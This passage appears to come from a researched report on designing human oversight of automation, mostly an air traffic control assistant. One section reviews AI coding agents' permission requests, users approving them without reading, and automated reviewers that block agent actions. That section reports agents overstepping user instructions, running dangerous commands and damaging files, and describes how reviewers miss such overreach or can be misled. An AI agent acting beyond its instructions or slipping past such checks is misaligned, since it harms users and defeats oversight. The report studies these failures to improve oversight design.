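Under management by consent, the controller can easily choose when to respond, because a proposal can wait until a radio exchange ends. With a short veto window, the notice has to interrupt immediately. Consent takes more button presses, but it may disturb the controller's other work less. That advantage disappears if proposals flash or sound an alarm until someone answers.

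### Permission requests from AI software agents

Programmers now face the same choice every day when they use coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit files and run commands to complete a task described in ordinary language. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally used management by consent, asking for approval before each file change or command.

Claude Code users approve almost every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. We can't tell from these rates alone whether anyone reads the requests. Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 requests are bad. A user who reads them all and refuses only the bad ones approves 97%, but so does a user who reads nothing and refuses 30 at random, letting through about 29 of the 30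 bad requests.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, a higher rate than for commands. They may read plans more carefully, but plans may also need changes more often, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure the difference in attention.

To measure attention, a researcher has to know which requests are bad. Anthropic had an outside company run a test with a known bad request on 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. At some point in each session, the test replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

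The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer would. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start, so fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. But the test shows that a person can keep approving requests with very little checking.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another had a model review the actions. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

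People who set standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

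Yan's figures imply that people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, each with a description of the action. The participants and tasks also differed between the two, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the smaller number of requests helped.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explains why the number of requests should matter by comparing a system that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers 500. The second system's routine requests draw on the limited attention that the reviewer needs for a dangerous one, even though referring more actions seems safer. At 10 seconds each, 500 requests would take 83 minutes a day.

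The content of the request matters as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that missing or uninformed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a request that did not make the effect clear. Approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script, for example, authorises whatever the script contains. Like Olson and Sarter's pilots, the user agrees to one action and gets more than they expected. Since all the reports describe failures, they cannot show how often each kind of approval goes wrong.

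Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Let the Agent Do It?* that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. An air traffic assistant that permanently stopped asking after 50 approvals in a row might be relying on approvals the controller gave because of fatigue.

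Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between vetoing one action and vetoing the assistant's whole approach. A controller who vetoes one takeover because of a difficult radio exchange may still want the next one. If they veto it because the assistant has misunderstood the arrival sequence, they should not have to veto each task that follows from that mistake separately.

### From approving each step to interrupting

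People let coding agents act without approval more often as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% at 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

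Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something needs attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the same data, emphasizes that experienced users intervene only slightly more often.

Not every interruption meant that someone had caught a mistake. About 32% were to add missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People the product didn't suit also probably left before their 750th session, so their absence may explain part of the trend.

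Interrupting an agent is more like reclaiming a task than using a veto window, because the user can step in at any time but completed actions remain. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes at the peak.

In software, a late interruption often does little harm because programmers can restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. Controllers cannot undo an instruction this way, because the aircraft has moved in the meantime. The habits of experienced programmers are therefore weak evidence that controllers could safely supervise the same way.

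### When developers replaced the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which automatic checks replace most approval requests. A separate model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or outside what the user asked for. In August, Anthropic made the mode the default on several plans.

The automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

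The check also makes mistakes. In tests of an earlier version, Anthropic found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

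OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often after the change. In an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Codex carried out 9,280 inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it needs no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After these refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in the other three.

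In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer caught 90.3% of the actions in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer can be misled and does not guarantee security.

Both systems keep management by consent for cases that the automatic check can't resolve. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user, who may not have followed the work up to that point, then has to judge requests from an agent that is already having trouble.

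## Showing the assistant's actions in the operator's own display

A person who hasn't followed an agent's work can't easily judge its next request, and a controller who hasn't followed the automation can't easily decide whether to veto a takeover or reclaim a task. Yet in most circumstances, people can't be aware of everything the automation does and still save mental effort. For this reason, *Delegation and transparency* (Miller, 2014) argues that transparency, the goal of showing operators everything the assistant is doing and why, makes no sense if designers take it literally.

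In the earlier worked example, handing over a 12-second task saved the controller 3 seconds. At four words a second, reading a dozen extra words of explanation would use up the whole saving.

Miller's alternative is to base the automation's reports on what the operator has delegated. If a controller tells an assistant to arrange routine transfers to the next sector for half an hour, the controller already knows what the assistant is doing and why. They need to know if the next sector refuses an aircraft, but a message about every normal transfer would only repeat what they expect.

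This works better for adaptable automation than for adaptive automation. When the system starts a takeover itself, the controller has given no instruction and may not expect it, so the notice has to include what the instruction would have contained, such as the flight and the task.

Another weakness of reporting only exceptions is that an assistant can report a problem only if its software detects one. If it is working on the wrong flight or from an outdated route, the software may detect nothing unusual, and the controller would have to see which flight and route the assistant is using to catch the mistake. This is a good reason to show more than Miller's argument seems to require. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) sets out a more general case for transparency. Operators who can see what the automation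 is doing, why, and what it will do next should be better at judging when to take over, and may also have less to remember.

### What fuller displays do for the operator

To test that case, van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments that compared displays with more and less of this information. In one experiment (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants used unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air to defend a military base. Software proposed plans, and participants had to pick the best one. The simplest display showed only the basic plan. A second added the software's reasons, and a third added the predicted outcome and how uncertain it was. With more information, participants accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones. Neither their own ratings nor eye-tracking showed any extra workload.

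Most of the other results were neutral or favourable. In an experiment where participants acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected advice on conflicts, fuller information led to fewer separation conflicts. Only two of the 17 experiments found higher workload, and in one of those, participants had more text to read. The benefits were clearest when people responded to proposals or supervised automation and stepped in when needed, but there was no clear pattern when they only watched.

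Twelve of the experiments used people who did not do the job in real life, mostly students or local residents, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The result also depended on the measure in one experiment, where situation awareness improved on a test of what participants knew about the situation but not in their ratings of their own awareness.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency brought a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. It also made people depend more on the automation. That helps when the automation is right, but an operator has a veto for when it is wrong.

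Tatasciore and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled six of their group's experiments, in which participants chose between two unmanned vehicles using software advice that was sometimes wrong. With the fuller display, participants made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and accepted more of the good advice. However, they did not reject more of the bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with whatever the software recommended.

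The design of the task suggests why. The fuller display included bar charts of the software's calculation, and an explanation built from an assistant's own data will often contain the assistant's mistakes. If the software had overlooked something, such as rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart. Participants had to notice a missing symbol or a wrong number on a chart that otherwise looked normal.

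Designers could keep the screen clear by showing details only on request. In the group's two most recent experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants could open the fuller display whenever they wanted. They opened it in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and about a fifth of participants never opened it. In the first experiment, they opened it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate. Designers can't count on on-request details as a safeguard, since an operator who suspects nothing has little reason to look.

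Other experiments by overlapping teams help designers choose which details to show. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that additional information improved decisions only when the software also made a recommendation. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a fuller display improved accuracy, but showing the software's confidence level did not.

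### Adaptive automation gave a different result

In the trial closest to an adaptive assistant, transparency led to worse results. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do four jobs at once on a computer. The software estimated each aviator's workload to decide when automation should help. Each aviator completed four sessions, covering every combination of two design choices: whether the display showed the automation's state and reasons, and whether the automation was optional or forced.

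The transparent display increased the aviators' workload (p = 0.002) and made them worse at multitasking and at monitoring the system. They understood and predicted the situation better with the opaque display. Voluntary handovers helped them maintain their understanding during the transfer of control. Overall results were best with the opaque display and voluntary handovers, and worst with the transparent display and forced handovers.

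The difference may have arisen because the aviators had to divide their attention among several jobs, while participants in the vehicle experiments considered one mission at a time. A controller in a busy sector is more like the aviators. The result also fits Miller's argument, because someone who has just agreed to a handover already knows much of what a transparent display would show. CODA's Proactive-Strong mode resembles the worst combination because the system starts the change and explains it, though the controller can veto it.

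Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with more information on demand or during particular phases of flight. One laboratory trial isn't enough to support that recommendation. The transparent display showed the automation's state and its reasons together, so the trial can't separate their effects on attention. A small mark showing who has a task may take much less attention than a sentence explaining why.

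### Marks the controller sees while scanning

In the earlier attention budget, checking ten flights took 8% of a controller's visual attention when done during the normal scan and 50% when done with separate looks. To get the lower figure, the designer has to put the information on something the controller already looks at.

The display should first show who has each task. In CODA's prototype, every flight is a card that sits in the controller's column or the assistant's column and moves across when responsibility changes. On a radar screen, a mark on the aircraft's label could show the same thing. A controller looking for conflicts would then see which flights the assistant is working on without searching a list.

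A second kind of mark, separate from the one for ownership, shows where a value came from. Participants in CODA's third workshop suggested "adding a CODA symbol" next to any parameter the assistant had changed. If the controller takes a flight back after the assistant has changed its transponder code, the symbol would still show that the code came from the assistant, so the controller would know which value to check.

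Such marks stop being useful if they pile up. If the assistant changes something every 20 seconds and the marks never disappear, there will be 30 of them after ten minutes, more than one per aircraft in a sector of twenty. If each mark lasts two minutes, only about six are visible at a time, and a controller who looks at every aircraft once a minute still has two chances to see each mark. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, warn that people may miss a signal on the screen, especially when other signals mask it. They also recommend showing data alongside past values, which for a transponder code could mean briefly leaving the old code next to the new one.

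Tasks awaiting a decision need their own place in the display. CODA's first design had a third column for unassigned tasks, but controllers questioned it and suggested putting these tasks "in the middle between the CODA and ATCO columns" (ATCO means air traffic control officer). The team removed the third column and now places a proposed task between the other two, so its position shows that the handover is not yet complete. Veyrié and colleagues also want the controller's column to distinguish tasks the assistant might take from those that always stay with the controller.

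None of this helps if controllers can't understand the symbols. One participant complained that controllers need to know "what each thing means". The researchers responded by letting controllers click on or hover over a task code for an explanation. Marsman and colleagues also recommend colours and shapes that seem familiar to controllers but not too similar to existing air traffic codes.

Some displays let the controller check the software's proposal against the traffic instead of reading the reasons for it. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes several that mark unsafe options in red. One draws red areas around the line representing an aircraft's heading and speed, so the controller can see which combinations would lead to a conflict. In 2024, Maastricht introduced a conflict-resolution display based on this idea.

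Controllers use these displays to find their own solutions, but they could also use them to check an assistant's proposals. If the assistant recommends slowing an aircraft by 20 knots to smooth the flow, the controller could see at a glance whether the new speed falls in a red area. This avoids some of the problem with the bar charts because the controller compares the proposal with the surrounding traffic rather than with the assistant's account of it. But if the display and the assistant both rely on the same incorrect flight plan, the proposal will still look safe.

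### Mode confusion

An operator who sees every task may still misunderstand the assistant if they are wrong about which mode it is in. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem, known as mode confusion, in airline cockpits in the 1990s. Cockpit automation could change modes without a direct command from the pilot, for instance when the aircraft reached a preset altitude. A pilot who missed the change would expect the wrong behaviour from the aircraft, or enter a command that meant something different in the new mode. Mode confusion is more likely when the automation changes modes without alerting the pilot.

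A missed mode change in CODA can cause errors even when the software works correctly, because ignoring a notice has opposite results in the two proactive modes. In the earlier example of a traffic rush, the system moved up to Proactive-Strong at 2:20 and back down to Proactive-Light at 10:00. Suppose the controller misses the second change. At 10:30, the assistant proposes to prepare a routine transfer. The controller ignores the notice, expecting the assistant to take the task, but the task stays with the controller. If the controller instead misses the change at 2:20, they ignore a proposal they don't want, and the assistant takes the task anyway.

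The prototype therefore shows the current mode at all times and signals every change. Controllers in the third workshop also wanted advance notice of changes. They suggested colouring the timeline by mode and showing five to six minutes of the past and the future. They said a change could affect their strategy about five minutes ahead, and that "three minutes becomes uncomfortable". Only two controllers took part in that session, so five minutes is a starting point for testing.

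A preview that long can only be a forecast. With the illustrative settings used earlier, the score must stay above the threshold for 20 seconds before the mode changes, so the system can be nearly certain of a change only in the last few seconds. If traffic turns out lighter than predicted, a controller who planned around the extra help won't get it. The preview should therefore look different from a change that has already started. Marsman and colleagues similarly distinguish between showing a change that is about to happen and showing the likely next mode. Some changes can't be previewed at all, such as leaving Proactive-Strong because a sensor has failed.

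The prototype also has a small triangle that shows whether traffic, tasks or the controller's mental state is causing the changes, with the present in grey and the forecast in blue. The workshop participants wanted less detail about their own mental state. The word "FATIGUE" was enough, as long as they could look up the rest. They thought constant feedback about themselves could distract them.

### One notification from event to response

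Veyrié and colleagues wanted each explanation to answer five questions a controller would ask about a change in the work, and left out how the prediction model works. The example in the table is a transponder code change in Proactive-Strong, in a hypothetical working version of CODA with a 15-second veto window.

| The controller's question | What CODA shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | A new mode, a new owner or a pending handover | A code change is about to move to the assistant |
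| Which flight or task? | The flight, the task, its present and next owner, and when it is due | Flight 417, transponder code, due in about a minute |
| Why now? | The condition that triggered the change | Traffic and task load are high |
| What happens next? | The result if the controller does nothing | The assistant takes the task in 15 seconds |
| What can I do? | The available choices, such as approve, veto, reclaim or inspect | Veto now, or reclaim until the assistant starts |

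The controller doesn't have to read five answers, because the card's position between the columns shows the pending handover and both owners, its place on the timeline shows when the task is due, and a button shows that a veto is possible. The notice can be as short as "417 code change, assistant in 15 s, traffic high", which takes a little over 2 seconds to read at four words a second.

Suppose the notice appears at 0:00, with a mark on flight 417's radar label. The controller finishes a radio call and looks at the notice at 0:06. The pilot of flight 417 has just reported an electrical problem, which the software has no record of, so the code change is no longer routine. The controller presses the veto button at 0:10. The card moves back to the controller's column, the assistant cancels the action, and the system logs the veto.

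If nothing is unusual, the controller can ignore the notice. The card moves to the assistant's column at 0:15, and the assistant starts the task at 0:50. Until then, the controller can reclaim the task. Afterwards, the new code appears on the aircraft's label with the assistant's symbol next to it, and the controller sees it on the next scan.

However, answering "Why now?" with "traffic high" gives a reason for the assistant to help but doesn't show that flight 417 needs a new code or that the assistant has picked the right one. A controller could agree that the sector is busy and still let a wrong code through. Replacing "traffic high" with the old and new codes would make the notice more useful for catching errors. Veyrié and colleagues do ask for a short description of what the assistant will change, when and within what limits, but this comes from the workshop findings and isn't one of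 the five questions. They have not tested whether the format helps controllers understand the assistant.

If the assistant announces a takeover every 20 seconds and the controller spends 3 seconds reading each notice, reading takes up 15% of the controller's time. The three former controllers whom Marsman and colleagues consulted warned against flooding people with notifications, because controllers have to maintain their mental picture of the traffic. In line with Miller's argument, the assistant could send fewer notices by interrupting the controller only when there is still a choice to make. It could show completed tasks as marks on the labels, without a separate message.

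### One screen or two

CODA's prototype ran on a dedicated screen. Veyrié and colleagues call this a compromise with the project's technical environment, and they prefer to put the most important information on the controller's existing displays. To understand a notice on a separate screen, the controller has to look away from the radar, read a flight number, find that flight on the radar and judge the proposal. A notice next to the aircraft on the radar removes most of those steps.

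Putting everything on the radar screen causes other problems. More symbols make the picture harder to read. Controllers may also mistake the assistant's suggestions for ordinary radar information and trust them accordingly, or associate them with the tools that warn of conflicts. A separate screen at least makes it obvious what comes from the assistant. Anything on an operational radar display also has to be certified, and engineers have to consider what happens to that display when the assistant fails.

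The best evidence on this choice comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale control room simulator. The first two dealt with local automation, such as controllers and protection systems for individual parts of the plant. Crews saw automatic activity next to the component it affected, and also had separate, more detailed displays and spoken messages.

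According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the crews in these two experiments responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations in the process and found the work less complex. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the spoken messages included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, an automated agent ran the plant's procedures, and two additional displays showed its current step, its previous and upcoming actions, and any alerts. The displays did not significantly change workload or situation awareness, but crews noticed fewer process deviations and checked less information with them than without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. If so, the displays gave the operators a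 second monitoring task.

The experiments don't prove that the separate displays were to blame. The third also had a different kind of automation, which did far more of the operators' work, and the first two had some separate displays too. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be careful about assuming that the benefits of transparency extend to automated agents. To isolate the effect of the display, a researcher would have to keep the assistant the same and change only where its information appears.

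Veyrié and colleagues propose a layered design. The mode, the owner of each task, pending handovers and the response buttons appear on or near the radar picture, the flight strips or the timeline. To limit clutter, detailed reasons, logs and diagnostic information stay in an adjacent panel, which the controller opens when needed. Consistent colours and shapes show which information comes from the assistant. However, even a small mark on the radar display would still need certification. Because the prototype had its own screen, CODA's simulation can't show whether the layered design would have reduced the controllers' workload.

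A layered display must also show when the assistant has stopped working. If its software crashes, a label may still show flight 417 as assigned to the assistant when nobody is handling the task. Marsman and colleagues want the interface to show "FAIL" clearly, along with the immediate consequences for the controller's own tasks. On the radar picture, every mark that assigns a task to the assistant would have to change at once, so that the controller can see which tasks have returned to them and which the assistant had already started.

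## Keeping the operator able to take work back

When an assistant fails, a display can show the controller which tasks have come back, but it can't restore the controller's awareness of what they stopped tracking while the assistant handled those tasks. A controller with the right to reclaim a task may still not know enough about the flight to do it well.

An operator who looks at a task less often saves attention but knows less about the task when something goes wrong, which is the main argument against reducing monitoring as far as possible.

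### From less attention to a poor takeover

Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, divides the out-of-the-loop problem into difficulty detecting that the system has failed and difficulty working out what state it is in. The operator then has to do the work by hand, possibly after a long time without practice.

Suppose an assistant is handling flight 417's transfer to the next sector. It contacts that sector but stops before telling the pilot to change frequency, and no alarm sounds. A controller doing the transfer personally would know that the frequency change came next, but one who has left it to the assistant may not notice the missing step until the aircraft nears the boundary. To finish the transfer, the controller must then find out whether the next sector has accepted the flight, and on what conditions.

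The middle step can be slow even with good data on the screen. Bainbridge pointed out that operators keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made, rather than raw readings. These results take time to build up. A label can show that flight 417 is at 33,000 feet, but not that someone kept it there to leave room for another aircraft to climb.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this mechanism in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that helps with decisions or makes them. After the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this loss was most likely caused by a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people take in less when they follow a decision than when they make it.

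More automation made recovery worse in this experiment, and a later meta-analysis recorded no significant effect of automation on how participants rated their workload. But navigation was their only task, so they had no other work on which to spend any attention they saved.

### Better routine performance, worse recovery

In that 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it worked at a higher level or took over later stages, such as deciding and acting. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and shows how consistently a measure rises or falls as automation increases.

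| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The correlations show only the direction of these effects, so a designer can't use them to estimate how many seconds of delay to expect.

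The evidence for the losses is weaker than it appears in the table. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily because they test for an effect only in the expected direction. With two-sided tests, only the gain in routine performance would be significant at the 5% level. All but four of the experiments used students as participants. One experiment with expert air traffic controllers found no effect on any measure.

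The most useful finding for designers comes from six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses an action. In these experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommend keeping people involved in decisions if they may have to take over. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and those two came from overlapping teams that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The recommendation is plausible, but −0.90 is not a reliable estimate of the effect.

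### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested these predictions with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. They found no support for the trade-off and concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that such systems are essentially unpredictable, so researchers should not try to deduce performance in them from general laws.

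Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who wrote the meta-analysis, replied with two main objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. First, the failure in the experiment was a valve that did not close, while the automation that guided the operators through their procedures kept working. An assistant that still works may well help people manage a broken valve. Second, the experiment measured knowledge of which plant readings mattered, but not awareness of their current values.

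Wickens and colleagues add that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to show a difference. The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

The objection about the valve is convincing. A controller whose assistant still works during an emergency is in a different position from one whose assistant has just failed. But the reply doesn't show that the trade-off holds for experts, and Wickens and colleagues agree that this is still an open question.

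In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe reports results that favour automation in another complex control setting. Workload ratings fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Disruption in the work is again different from a failure of the automation, so these results don't settle the dispute either.

### Taking back a missed conflict

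In the most relevant recent experiment, 204 students worked through three 30-minute scenarios of simulated air traffic control, with about eight aircraft in the sector at a time (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*).

For half of the students, the software resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the other half, it highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the student had to judge which pairs would come too close and then act. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

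Students whose software usually resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed than the other group did, a moderate effect (0.46 standard deviations). They resolved about as many of the missed conflicts, with no significant difference between the groups, and raised fewer false alarms. Their workload ratings were somewhat lower, but not significantly (p = 0.08).

The importance of a twelve-second delay depends on the situation. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 480 knots each get 3.2 nautical miles closer in that time, more than half of the required five-mile separation. The same delay would hardly matter for a late transponder code.

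Lost skill probably does not explain the delay, because both groups had just spent an hour judging pairs of aircraft and half an hour practising the simulation by hand. The more likely cause is that the students with the lower degree of automation were already assessing converging pairs, while the others had less reason to. If so, more practice before the shift would not have removed the delay.

### Predicting a poor takeover

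Griffiths and colleagues also asked whether a system could predict that someone would take over badly. Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers compared each student's ratings before each failure with that student's average.

The odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that a student's workload was above their own average, and by a factor of 1.40 for each point that their fatigue was. When trust was higher than usual, the odds were higher by a factor of 1.36. These patterns did not differ reliably between the two kinds of automation.

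By contrast, an earlier study from the same group, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024), found that workload had no effect on recovery and that rising trust slowed it among students with average or high trust. Fatigue made some students recover faster. When Griffiths and colleagues repeated the analysis for the same kind of automation, the effects of trust and fatigue did not replicate.

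A designer relying on the first study would treat rising trust as a warning, but the second study suggests it can be a good sign. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the first concerned speed and the second accuracy. But the findings are too unstable to use for deciding when a controller is fit to take work back.

The workload result is still a reason for caution. If an adaptive assistant fails in a busy period, the controller has to take the work back when they may be least able to handle it.

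### Returning the task at intervals

Designers can try to keep the operator ready to take over by returning some work before anything fails, but this always reduces how much work the assistant saves. Hilburn, who studied adaptive decision aids and mental workload, suggests that designers may have to accept smaller savings.

| Remedy | What it mainly helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Return the task at intervals | Noticing failures | Manual work on a schedule, and extra handovers |
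| Return tasks when vigilance falls | Noticing failures | Sensors, false alarms and more work for a tired operator |
| Keep part of the work manual | Understanding the situation and keeping skills | Less help on every shift |
| Train for takeovers | Diagnosing the failure and acting | Simulator time and staff cover |

Scheduled returns have the clearest experimental support. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used the flight task from the 1993 complacency experiment, in which people had to catch engine faults that the automation missed.

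Midway through the second of three half-hour sessions, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. Another group did so only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. After the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over the task.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers for the US Navy, includes an earlier account by the same research group. Detection averaged about 35% before the return to manual control and 62% after it. Experienced pilots also improved, although they started from a higher level.

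The benefit faded over the next few blocks. In another experiment, participants took the task back twice, for 10 minutes each time with 20 minutes of automation in between, and their monitoring stayed better. Under that schedule, the operator does the task by hand a third of the time, so the assistant saves at most two-thirds of the work it otherwise would.

Returning tasks too often causes other problems. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people steered by hand but could automate the steering for two minutes at a time. A preliminary analysis found that performance fell as the number of switches rose, though it fell less when people chose when to switch. The right interval probably depends on how long a person needs to get back into the task, and a schedule that works for engine gauges may not suit traffic.

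These experiments also measured only whether people noticed failures. Participants did not have to work out the state of a half-finished job or continue it under pressure. Regular returns to manual control may help with that too, but detection rates don't measure it.

Giving the task back only to people who monitor badly would spare everyone else the work. Researchers can identify these people in the laboratory because they know how many failures each person has missed. The system would need another way to measure monitoring in a control room, where nobody knows about a failure that everyone has missed.

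### Returning work when vigilance falls

Di Flumeri and colleagues tried to decide when to return work to controllers by measuring their vigilance. In their simulation of approach traffic at Munich, automation did nearly everything, and 14 professional controllers stepped in only for conflicts or emergencies. Each controller worked one 45-minute scenario with fixed automation and one in which the level of automation could change every five minutes.

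If brain signals showed mostly low vigilance, the controller had to accept aircraft by hand and act on predicted conflicts. The display also highlighted aircraft the controller had not looked at recently. When vigilance recovered, the automation resumed those tasks. This is the opposite of the night-shift fault in CODA's rule, where signs of drowsiness could lead the assistant to take over more.

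The share of time the system classed as low vigilance fell from 60% with fixed automation to 39% with adaptation (p = 0.002). This evidence is partly circular, like the evidence for the brain-activity trigger tested on student controllers. Eye tracking gave some independent support, since controllers looked at newly arrived aircraft sooner in the adaptive scenario (p = 0.045).

Average workload ratings rose from 38 to 43. The difference was not significant, but designers should expect a rise from a method that works by giving people more to do.

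The experiment did not measure how well the controllers did their jobs, and the automation did not fail in a way that tested a takeover. The experiment also did not compare the brain signal with giving controllers the extra work at random times, so a simple schedule might have worked as well. At the lower level of automation, controllers also had a larger sector and were asked questions about the traffic, and the experiment can't separate these effects from those of the returned tasks. Four of the researchers worked for BrainSigns, a company in this field.

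Giving work to someone because they are losing vigilance also carries a risk. In the study by Griffiths and colleagues, fatigue made people less likely to resolve missed conflicts. A drowsy controller can reasonably take back a few routine transfers, but handing them a developing conflict is a poor way to restore their alertness.

### Preserving skill

Operators can lose awareness within one shift, but they lose skill over months or years. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An assistant could similarly look safe in a trial with experienced controllers and become less safe as controllers who have always used it replace them.

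There is very little evidence on how fast this would happen. None of the experiments Johnson pooled measured skill over the long term. Two tested how well people worked by hand after using adaptive automation. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

Without better evidence, a moderate amount of manual work is a sensible precaution. A control centre could have controllers do every third routine transfer themselves, or work some quiet periods without the assistant. Any amount chosen now is a guess until someone measures controllers' skills over several years.

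The operator can also keep one part of every task. In a flight experiment described in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified a target, and the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this arrangement than under full automation. In air traffic control, the assistant could prepare a transfer and leave the final decision to the controller. This would keep the controller involved, but every transfer would need their attention.

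Controllers can practise taking work back in training instead of during their shifts. A simulator exercise can stop the assistant halfway through a transfer in heavy traffic, so that the controller has to find out what it has already done. The controller then practises diagnosis as well as manual skill. The training should include failures that controllers don't expect, because an announced failure doesn't test whether they notice it.

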